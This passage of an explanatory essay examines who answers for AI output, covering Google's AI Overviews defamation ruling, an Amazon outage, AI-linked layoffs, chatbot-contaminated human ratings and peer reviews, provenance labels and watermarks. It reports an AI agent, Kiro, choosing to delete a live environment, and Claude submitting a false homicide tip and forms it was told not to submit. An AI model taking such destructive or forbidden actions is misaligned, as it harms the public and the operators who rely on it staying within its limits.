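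The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that apparently nobody gave evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had built it. The tribunal didn't need to know this to decide who had to pay, but it isn't certain that a machine wrote the wrong advice. A chatbot in 2022 might have composed the advice itself or repeated a stock answer that an employee had typed in. Anyone fixing the chatbot would need to know which, because editing a stock answer is much less work than repairing a faulty text generator.

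### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries displayed with search results. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a Munich publishing house. The resulting overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and included advice on what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about another business, and the warning did not mention the publisher.

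The publisher and a related company complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google answered that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), granted the two companies most of the interim injunction they had asked for. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the injunction.

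Google argued that, like a search engine, it had only displayed other people's information automatically, so it had to act only when someone pointed out an obvious violation. It said users could see from the links that the content came from other websites, and knew not to trust AI output blindly. It also presented real complaints from the publisher's customers, and said the disputed text had since disappeared.

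German courts are lenient with search engines because they can't check every page they link to and people need them to find things online. The Munich court held that neither reason applies to AI Overviews, since Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it and people can search without overviews. The court gave most weight to the claims in the overview that appeared on none of the linked pages, including the connection to the other business. The publisher couldn't sue the owners of those pages over these claims because they hadn't written them.

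The court was not persuaded by the argument about users either. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline that makes a complete claim. A newspaper is liable for such a headline even if readers could find the correct information in the article. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every overview against its sources.

According to the judgment, Google's AI produced the statement, and Google has to answer for it because only Google controls the AI and its algorithms. A machine can therefore be the author of a statement while a company is accountable for it. The court did not need to find Google at fault, because German law allows this kind of order without fault. In Moffatt's case, by contrast, the tribunal blamed the airline for carelessness.

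Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability very unusual. Google responded that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). That may be how they were designed, but this overview contained a connection that appeared in none of its sources. Google planned to appeal, according to So (2026) in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, and a higher court could still apply the more lenient rule for search engines.

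Both companies defended themselves but still made corrections. Air Canada noted the chatbot's error before it denied liability for it. By the time of the Munich judgment, Google's overviews warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. Google attributed the change to machine learning. The new text corrects the error about one publisher, but it doesn't show that the system has stopped confusing other companies with similar names. A company that has to pay for such errors has more reason to look for them before anyone complains.

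### The Amazon outage

Air Canada and Google tried to distance themselves from what their software had written. When an AI agent was involved in an outage at Amazon, the company defended the agent and blamed a person.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other businesses. In mid-December 2025, a tool that AWS customers use to track their spending stopped working for 13 hours. In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cited four people who said engineers had let Kiro, an AI programming agent that Amazon uses and sells, change the system. Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software ran.

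Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest:

| | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| **Kiro's part** | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | Its involvement was a "coincidence", since any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem |
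| **Permissions** | AI tools get the same permissions as the engineer using them | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| **Approval** | No second person had to approve the changes, as would be normal | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| **Scale** | 13 hours, "small but entirely foreseeable" | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| **Another outage** | An earlier one involved a different AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

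Amazon's statements about the other outage seem to conflict. It first told the Financial Times that "in both instances" the cause was user error, then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the earlier incident disrupted only internal systems, and Amazon had said that it didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service".

After the December outage, Amazon gave staff more training and introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, so a second person has to check a change before it takes effect. Amazon did not deny in either of its replies that Kiro deleted the environment.

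Others introduced errors when they retold the story. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its entry *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary that blames Kiro for both outages and describes its changes as "unauthorized". The Financial Times had linked the earlier outage to Amazon Q Developer, and its sources said the engineers had allowed Kiro to make the changes. The complaint was that Kiro had hardly any restrictions, but a reader who relied on the summary would think it had bypassed them.

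In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. Roytburg reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) that a document for an internal meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The two versions alone don't show whether the deletion was a cover-up or the correction of a hasty draft.

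Amazon said that none of the March incidents involved code written by AI, and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI". That is hard to accept, because the tool's wrong advice was one of the causes, along with the outdated wiki and the engineer's trust in the tool.

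### Why both explanations can be true

On the Financial Times' account, Kiro's decision to delete the environment, the excessive permissions and the missing second approval all count as causes under the test that Porter and colleagues recommend, because each was probably necessary for the outage. "User error" and "the agent did it" refer to different causes among these three.

A simple formula shows how the parts combine:

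**Outages = tasks × share with excessive permissions × share in which the agent chooses a destructive step × share that nobody stops**

Suppose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year, 2% of them with permission to delete a live system. If the agent deletes the system in 0.5% of those cases and nobody reviews the change, there are ten outages a year. A peer review that catches 80% of the deletions would reduce that to two. Without review, cutting either the share of tasks with that permission or how often the agent deletes the system to a tenth would reduce it to one a year, and doing both would reduce it to one every ten years.

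The repairs also protect different people. Peer review inside Amazon doesn't protect another company whose engineers run Kiro with overly broad permissions. Changing Kiro to always ask before deleting a live system would protect every customer, but it wouldn't stop an engineer or another tool from using the same permissions to delete the system. If Amazon believes the AI's involvement was a coincidence, it has good reason to repair its access controls and little reason to change Kiro.

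Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It could test this by comparing how often engineers and agents with the same permissions choose a destructive step for the same kind of task. Even if the rates were equal, agents could cause more outages if they did more of the work. Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

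"User error" is also vague about who the user is. The engineer who started Kiro may not be the person who gave the role too many permissions, and may not have known how broad those permissions were. In that case the engineer would be in a moral crumple zone. Amazon's repairs addressed this problem better than its label did, since mandatory peer review changes the system and doesn't just warn the engineer.

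### Layoffs attributed to AI

Employers can gain by exaggerating AI's role in layoffs. Shareholders may think a company is efficient if it cuts jobs because of AI, but badly run if it cuts them because it hired too many people. The term "AI washing" now covers this practice as well as claims like those Nate's founder allegedly made.

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas tracks the reasons American employers give for job cuts. According to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total. The figure for the same months of 2025 was 54,694. These figures are based on employers' stated reasons, which sometimes change.

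In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that efficiency gains from AI would allow the company to employ fewer people. When it cut about 14,000 jobs that October, Jassy told investors the reason was "culture", while a company memo about the same cuts mentioned "transformative technology". Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs in January. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, reports that Amazon attributed the January cuts to reducing bureaucracy, but *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) lists them among cuts for which, in "almost all" cases, the company cited AI as the main reason.

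"Because of AI" can also mean several things. AI may already do the work of the people who lost their jobs, the employer may only expect that it will, or the employer may need the money to buy AI, even if the AI can't do their work. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), the researcher Mark Ma reports that some companies began laying people off before they invested heavily in AI, to free up money for it. Such a company can truthfully link its layoffs to AI, but readers would be wrong to conclude that software replaced the workers.

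Several analysts suspect that many of these claims are false. The consultancy Oxford Economics concluded in January 2026 that companies did not seem to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. It suspected that some companies were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" to hide past over-hiring (Fortune, 2026). The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) found fairly stable employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, and cited a study in which companies that adopted AI employed 10% more people two years later.

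National statistics are a weak test of individual layoffs, though. The United States has about 160 million jobs, so even if software had caused all 142,393 cuts, they would amount to less than 0.1% of jobs and would not visibly change the national figures. An analysis from January 2026 would also miss most of the cuts linked to AI. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) gives a total of more than 180,000 between May 2023 and August 2026, of which 112,000 came in 2026, so the analysis could cover only about 70,000.

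Blaming AI for layoffs may not benefit companies financially. Ma and colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years. On average, share prices hardly moved when a company announced layoffs linked to AI, and in more than half of the cases the reaction was negative or close to zero. One exception was the payments company Block, whose shares jumped after it said AI would let it cut about 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce.

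Employers may still have engaged in AI washing even if the average is near zero. Managers may have expected a rise that didn't happen, or avoided a fall that an honest explanation would have caused. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher would have to compare similar layoffs that differ only in the reason the company gave.

The accusers often have interests of their own. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, said some companies blame AI for unrelated layoffs. He may be right, but OpenAI sells AI and benefits if people think AI eliminates fewer jobs. In November 2026 the airline Qantas announced 850 job cuts as part of an AI-based overhaul that also moved some office work overseas. Duneja (2026), in *The AI layoff question*, reports that a union accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". The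 union also has a stake, because it represents the affected workers. AI and cheaper staff abroad could each have replaced some of them.

### The box on New York's layoff notices

Large employers in New York must notify the state before a mass layoff. Since March 2025, the form has included a box for "technological innovation or automation" as a reason, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. The National Law Review found that in just over a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed AI or automation. In December 2026, Giella also reported that none had, but for "the year since" the change, so it is unclear whether anyone had checked the latest notices.

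It is surprising that none of the 160 companies ticked the box. If only 2% of companies had reason to tick it, and all of those filled in the form honestly, the chance of seeing no ticks would be about 4%. If 10% had reason to, the chance would be about one in 20 million. If the notices are accurate, then, automation probably played a part in very few of these layoffs, yet employers across the country cited AI for a fifth of their cuts. The two figures cover different places and periods, and one is based on jobs and the other on companies, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

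A more likely explanation is that employers are addressing different audiences. A chief executive who tells investors about AI's efficiency hopes to impress them. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* points out that making the same admission on a public form about layoffs could damage the company's reputation. Leaving the box empty also avoids further questions. The count of public statements may therefore be too high and the count of ticked boxes too low.

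The form's wording makes it easy to leave the box empty. An employer that cut jobs to pay for AI, or because it expects AI to do the work next year, could reasonably decide that automation was not the reason. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, says that without clear guidance on what counts and whether employers must answer, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

Many job losses never appear on the form. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, explains that an employer with at least 50 full-time staff must file a notice if it lays off 250 of them, or at least 25 who make up a third of the workforce at one site. A company with 600 people at a single site could lay off 190 of them without filing. It could also use AI instead of replacing people who leave, and no form would record that.

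From July 2027, California will require employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. But Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law doesn't change the size thresholds or penalties, so smaller cuts will still go unreported. New York's legislature has passed a broader bill that would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce. In August 2026 its supporters were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

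### Evidence an outsider would need

An action log, which records each command as a system carries it out, could settle much of the dispute over the Amazon outage if it distinguished the agent from the engineer. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company treats AI tools as an extension of the person using them. If the tools also act under that person's account name, Kiro's deletion of the environment could be logged as the engineer's, just as Fujitsu's remote entries in Horizon could appear to come from a branch.

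The log should also keep the engineer's instructions, because "fix this error" leaves an agent far more to decide than "rebuild the environment". It should record which permissions the agent used, who granted them and when.

A record of approvals would show whether Kiro requested approval before deleting anything. If the engineer read the plan and agreed to it, "user error" is a fair description. If the broad permissions let Kiro delete without approval, no person chose the deletion, although someone chose the permissions. The time between each request and its approval also matters, because an engineer who approved fifty requests in ten minutes can't have examined them closely, so the approvals would mainly identify someone to blame.

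When words cause the harm, an outsider needs a copy of what the user saw to prove it. In Munich, Google would not concede that the disputed overviews had appeared, pleading that it did not know. The publisher proved that they had with emails that had the overviews attached and a printout of a later results page. Someone who only hears from a customer that Google called them a fraud will have no such copy, and the next search may produce different text.

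Documents from before the announcement can help establish why a company laid people off, which no log records. They could show which tasks the AI was already doing and how well, and whether managers had set the number of cuts before anyone had tested the software. If an employer says AI replaced a team but later hires people in another country for the same work, AI was at most part of the reason.

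These records usually all belong to the organisation under suspicion, which can choose what to publish. Public knowledge of the December outage comes from Amazon and anonymous employees, some of whom were sceptical of AI tools, so neither side is neutral. An independent investigator would need the power to demand the original logs and earlier drafts, such as the document that first mentioned AI-assisted changes. The logs would also have to be copied promptly to somewhere the company couldn't edit them. The branch managers who sued the Post Office eventually got Fujitsu's fault records examined in court, but the judgment on Horizon's bugs came 20 years after the first branches received the software.

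## AI output recorded as human: ratings, reviews and a false police tip

Even people who doubt Amazon's account of its outage know that an AI agent was involved. AI developers, survey researchers and conference organisers often don't know whether AI was involved in the judgments they collect from people. When someone submits a chatbot's answer, it enters the data as a human opinion. Nobody complains, because nothing seems to have gone wrong, but anyone who relies on the data may draw the wrong conclusion about what people think.

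### How human ratings train a model

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read a question with two possible answers and pick the one they like better. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of answer people pick. The developer then adjusts the chatbot over many rounds so that its answers score well.

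In the usual version, the gap between two answers' scores depends on how often people prefer one to the other:

**Reward difference = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))**

Here p is the share of ratings that favour the first answer. If the ratings split evenly, the difference is zero. If fewer than half favour the first answer, the difference is negative and training steers the chatbot away from that answer.

Now suppose that some raters paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice as their own:

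**Observed preference = (1 − s) × human rate + s × machine rate**

Suppose people choose a blunt, correct answer over a vague, flattering one 60% of the time, and a chatbot does so 30% of the time. If 40% of the ratings came from the chatbot, the blunt answer is chosen in 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48% of them, so the flattering answer wins.

| Share of ratings from a machine | Observed preference for the blunt answer | Reward difference |
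|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 1% | 59.7% | 0.39 |
| 20% | 54% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 48% | −0.08 |
| 80% | 36% | −0.58 |

The ranking flips once machines supply more than a third of the ratings. At 40%, the ratings favour flattery only slightly, but people prefer the blunt answer. Collecting more ratings won't help if the same share comes from chatbots, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the 48% preference for the blunt answer. No share of machine ratings could reverse the ranking if the chatbot, like the people, preferred the blunt answer more than half the time.

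A developer who later hears that the chatbot flatters its users would probably check the ratings and find that those recorded as human favor flattery. The reward model would have predicted these ratings correctly, so the developer could reasonably blame human taste and leave the training unchanged.

Developers also use AI ratings openly, because they are quick and cheap. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method, for example, a model compares answers against written principles. These ratings can also be bad, but the developer knows which ones came from a machine, and can change the model's instructions or check its choices against a sample of human ones. A developer who knows both s and the machine's rate can also calculate the human rate: (48% − 0.4 × 30%) ÷ 0.6 = 60%. This isn't possible when raters secretly use a chatbot, because the developer knows neither number.

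### Early estimates from crowd workers

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave the first widely cited estimate of language model use by crowd workers. Researchers had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay, summarise abstracts of medical papers. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise AI-written summaries, they estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

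A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated AI use at about 30% when the instructions did not mention it. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half. But when workers were asked not to use AI, their summaries contained fewer of the keywords carrying essential information. A researcher who rejected incomplete summaries could therefore end up favouring those written by a chatbot.

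These figures are from 2023 and cover a task that is unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, since the worker only has to paste in an abstract. They don't measure how often people let a chatbot choose between two answers.

### What workers' chat histories show

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) examined ChatGPT histories and Prolific records donated by 408 people. These people used ChatGPT at least weekly and took part in studies on Prolific, a platform that recruits paid research participants. Together, the donated data covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

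The researchers looked for chats that overlapped in time with a submission. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then judged whether ChatGPT's output had answered a question in the study or materially contributed to an answer. By that measure, workers had ChatGPT's help on 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years. About 68% of the workers had used it this way at least once, but 21 of the 408 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

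Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. Of those they asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help with a study. The rest took part in a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Each person reported only how many statements on a list were true, and the researchers compared the counts for lists with and without the statement about AI. This gave an estimate of 14%, which was not reliably different from 11%.

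Both figures look low compared with the chat histories. About 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of these had used it on a study, at least 43% of the whole sample should have said yes. Some may have forgotten asking ChatGPT one quick question, since the 408 donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each.

Classifier errors could also have inflated the 68%. If the AI model wrongly counted one submission in 2,000 as assisted, those errors would explain only a twentieth of the 1% figure, but a worker with 1,750 submissions would have a 58% chance of at least one, assuming the errors were independent. Human annotators checked 100 submissions and mostly agreed with the model (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance), but 100 submissions are too few to reveal an error that rare.

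The 1% figure is more reliable, but it also has gaps. More than three-quarters of the donors used another AI service more than once a month, and their ChatGPT histories would not show any help they got from it. On the other hand, people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average Prolific worker does.

### From survey answers to ratings

If the 1% figure also held for the ratings that train AI models, it would have little effect. In the earlier example, the preference for the blunt answer would fall from 60% to 59.7%. But that figure is an average across 127,000 studies, and individual studies could differ greatly from it. Assistance was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, and a rating project may depend on a small panel. If three people each supply a third of the ratings and one of them always asks a chatbot, s is one third, and any further increase would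 flip the ranking.

Ratings are also hard to check. Prolific's optional detector screens only open-ended answers, but Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers. A choice between two answers contains no text for a detector to analyze. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, about the same share as for the others. Of the AI-assisted submissions to studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI, researchers had made a decision on 60, and they approved all of them.

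Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers across many studies as well as checking single answers, which makes sense when a few people cause most of the problem. A developer could similarly mix into raters' work some pairs of answers on which supervised human raters nearly always disagree with popular chatbots. A rater who sided with the chatbots on one pair might just have unusual taste, but that would be an unlikely explanation for ten in a row.

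The choice of platform may matter more than any of these checks. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), which surveyed 250 participants in total, found AI use ranging from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. These percentages are rough because the sample was small and split among several conditions, but the difference is large. With 80% AI use, the 60% preference in the example would appear as 36%. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which can reveal pasted text but not whether a participant used AI to decide which button to click.

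Estimates from open-ended questions vary just as much. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites research by Zhang, Xu and Alvero in which 34% of participants on a major crowdsourcing platform said they had used a language model to answer such questions. That is a share of people, so it can't be compared directly with a share of submissions. The paper also notes that most detectors are built for long texts, while survey answers are short, often fragmentary and spread over several boxes.

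Some researchers resort to reading the answers for signs of AI. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) examined two surveys its research team had run on Prolific and identified 49 suspect responses by their repetitive sequencing, uniform phrasing and superficial personal details, with a detector as a further check. Those are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but a bored engineer could write that way too, and nobody knows how many of the 49 were written by people.

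An AI agent can also complete a whole survey on its own. This still seems rare. Sehgal and colleagues cite evidence that agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents but only 17% of AI agents passed a video attention check. The check wouldn't stop someone who watches the video and then asks a chatbot what to answer.

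### Peer reviews at ICLR 2026

Scientists rely on one another's reviews to decide which papers to publish. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) reports an estimate that AI fully generated about 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. The estimate came from Pangram, whose detector had flagged most of *Shy Girl*.

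Another detector gives a very different figure. *Sem-Detect* (2026) introduces a tool that works on the meaning of a review, and compares its results with those of Pangram's EditLens on about 600 randomly chosen ICLR papers:

| How the detector classified the reviews | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Human, refined by AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

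Adding the first two rows shows that the tools' results differ less than they seem to. EditLens found signs of AI in 56% of the reviews and Sem-Detect in 66%. The results differ mainly on whether the chatbot supplied the judgment or only polished the wording, which would matter a great deal to a conference chair. Nobody has a record of how the reviewers worked, so the comparison can't show which tool is right.

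Detector errors affect such estimates in a predictable way:

**Flagged share = true share × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true share) × false positive rate**

A false positive rate of 1% would hardly change an estimate this high, since a true share of 21% would appear as about 22%. For something as rare as AI help on Prolific, the same error would turn a true share of 1% into 2%. If Sem-Detect's 5% were correct and EditLens missed nothing, EditLens would have to wrongly flag a fifth of all the other reviews to reach 24%. Pangram's earlier classifier did well enough in tests that such a high error rate is hard to believe for reviews people wrote entirely by themselves, but it could happen with reviews that a chatbot had heavily reworded.

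*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), which studied ICLR and the journal *Nature Communications*, used a detector with only two categories, which had to assign reviews written with both human and AI input to one or the other. The paper cautions that its percentages probably leave out many reviews in which a person made the scientific judgments and AI improved the writing. All the AI reviews created for the study came from one model, DeepSeek Reasoner, so the detector may do worse on reviews by other chatbots.

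*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) notes that ICLR 2026 permitted language models for writing reviews, so an AI-written review there did not necessarily break a rule. NeurIPS 2025, another large machine-learning conference, prohibited them for core reviewing tasks. Even where AI-written reviews are allowed, whoever decides on a paper needs to know how many of the opinions are independent. If two of three reviewers ask the same chatbot and both report that the experiments are too small, the chair sees two experts agreeing, though one program may have produced both objections.

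In 2026, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly identified AI review, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). Authors and committee members who answered a survey preferred these reviews to human ones on some measures, including technical accuracy. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that they also thought the AI reviews were more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues and contain technical errors.

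An author who finds an invented flaw in one of the AAAI reviews knows that a machine wrote the review and can report the error to the people who run the system. If the same error appears in a review signed as an anonymous reviewer's, the author can only complain about a careless colleague.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model taking part in an automated test, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved homicide through their public website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of incident as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have".

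The test involved inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and performing them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude was instructed not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. On a page about a real killing, Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. It left the name and contact fields empty.

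The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the department did not know about it until Anthropic called. Anthropic had found the tip in its own test records on 28 September, more than two months after Claude sent it. The police say the company told them on 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

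Anthropic says Claude seems to have been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, and it matters for deciding how to retrain the model. But Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) points out that a tip form has no way to separate an example from testimony. Claude wrote the tip, and Anthropic is accountable for it because the company sent the model to live websites with instructions that did not rule out submitting the tip.

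### What the police could have known

If an officer had opened the message, the text would have given two reasons to doubt it. The tip mentioned "the description", but the page contained no description of the killer. It also asked the police to make contact without saying how. Neither suggests that a machine wrote the tip, because frightened witnesses leave out their names and people who half-remember a news report mix up details. The tip was also only about 30 words long, too short for an AI detector to classify with much confidence.

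An officer who took the tip seriously might have looked for a witness who did not exist. One who decided it was false would probably have blamed a prankster. Neither would have had a reason to contact Anthropic, so the correction had to start with the company, which had the transcript and could match it to the form. If Anthropic had deleted its records or kept quiet, the tip would still look like something a person had sent.

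In their statement, police credited human-review safeguards with limiting the damage, according to Novaknown, but the spam filter stopped the tip before anyone reviewed it. Officers might have caught it if the filter had let it through, but this incident doesn't show that they would have. It also doesn't show that the filter detected an AI, since it may have reacted to something as simple as the empty fields.

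Claude's other submissions suggest that form-filling errors could become a nuisance if there were more of them. Novaknown also cites reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, and that the department processed none of them. In a related test, Claude several times submitted a form it had been told not to submit, because it expected another confirmation page.

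### Ways for an agent to identify itself

A website usually receives little information about who is using it. A browser sends its name and version with each request, and an AI agent can identify itself in that field, but anyone can fake the name. An agent that operates an ordinary browser also looks much like a person.

A digital signature is harder to fake. Under Web Bot Auth, a scheme that the internet company Cloudflare has promoted, the operator of an agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. A valid signature shows which operator sent the request, but not whether the request's contents are true.

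In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues made a broader proposal to give each running copy of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information about the system. One of their reasons was that an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident. The most useful information for the Philadelphia police would have been a contact at Anthropic who could find the transcript.

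These schemes would have helped only if Anthropic's test software had used them and the tip site had checked for them. The site would also have had to include the result in the tip, because an officer reading an email can't see how the original request was signed. A missing signature proves nothing, since a fraudster can leave it out and so can a company that didn't expect its agent to submit anything.

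Website owners can also write instructions for AI agents. Xu and Malkin recommend including survey instructions and questions aimed at AI, and the owner of a tip form could ask automated systems to stop or to identify themselves in a particular box. An agent built to deceive would ignore the request. Claude apparently wasn't trying to deceive anyone, so one sentence on the form might have been enough to make it stop or identify itself, though nobody has tested this on the Philadelphia site.

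The reverse approach is for people to prove that they are human. Adler and colleagues (2024) proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people show a website that they are real without revealing who they are. Moltbook, by contrast, had to keep humans out. Requiring credentials on a police tip line could put off witnesses who don't trust the promise of anonymity, and losing one genuine witness might harm an investigation more than receiving several false tips. Credentials wouldn't solve the problem with ratings either, because a rater who clicks on whatever a chatbot recommends is still a real person.

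## Labels that show where content came from

A provenance label is a mark or record attached to content, unlike a personhood credential, which is used to verify a person. The two main kinds are signed records, which accompany a file and describe how it was made, and watermarks, which are patterns within the content. Both depend on something the maker added on purpose, whereas AI detectors can only estimate a text's origin from the text itself.

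### How a signed record works

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and apps display the records as Content Credentials. Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing the standard in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification. The camera records facts about the picture, called assertions, such as the time and the camera's model. It also computes a hash of the image, a short code that would be different if even one pixel changed. It then combines the assertions and the hash in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest. An AI image generator can do the same, except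 that its assertions name the generator.

Next, the photographer brightens the picture and exports it. The pixels have changed, so the old hash no longer matches. The editing program writes and signs a new manifest that lists the original as an ingredient and records the edit. C2PA recommends adding a manifest only at significant moments, such as an export, because signing takes effort and a long chain is harder to check. If the photographer removes an assertion, such as the location, the new manifest records that something is missing.

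A reader's software then checks, in the order C2PA sets out, the signature, the time-stamp, the revocation status of the signer's credentials, the assertions, the ingredients and finally the image itself. It can also look up the signer on a trust list. C2PA (2025) describes one list for signers and another for time-stamping services. The time-stamps matter because signing credentials expire, and a reader in ten years will need to know that they were valid when the image was signed.

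### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the signer's key signed the record, and that neither the record nor the image has changed since. It doesn't prove that the record is true, so the reader still has to decide whether to trust the signer. It also doesn't verify the caption or headline, so a correctly signed photograph of a 2019 flood is still misleading under a headline about a flood this week.

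The record may not identify a person either. The credentials on files made with Claude show only that Claude was involved, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Someone harmed by such a file could at least learn from the credentials which company to contact, information the Philadelphia police could not have got from the false tip.

A dishonest signer could produce a false record, and OpenAI acknowledges that records can get lost when people upload, convert or screenshot a file. OpenAI therefore also adds an invisible watermark to its images. It says the watermark may survive changes that destroy the record, but generally carries less information.

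### How a text watermark works

Text that someone copies out of a chatbot leaves any file record behind, so developers put the mark in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the favoured-word method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the chatbot picks each word, a program uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into favoured and other words. (Strictly, it divides tokens, which are words or parts of words.) It then makes the favoured words somewhat more likely. If they had a combined probability P before, they now have:

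**New probability = P × e^δ ÷ (P × e^δ + 1 − P)**

Here δ is the strength of the bias. A δ of 0.62 can raise the favoured words' combined chance from 50% to 65%. But if the chatbot gives a 99% chance to a word that isn't favoured, the favoured words' combined chance rises only from 1% to 1.8%. The mark therefore builds up mainly where several words would do. A larger δ or a smaller favoured list makes the mark stronger in short texts, but may make the writing worse.

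To check a text, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the favoured words:

**z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))**

T is the number of words, g is the number of favoured words, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the favoured list. A person who doesn't know the lists will use about γT favoured words, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count, as *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) explains.

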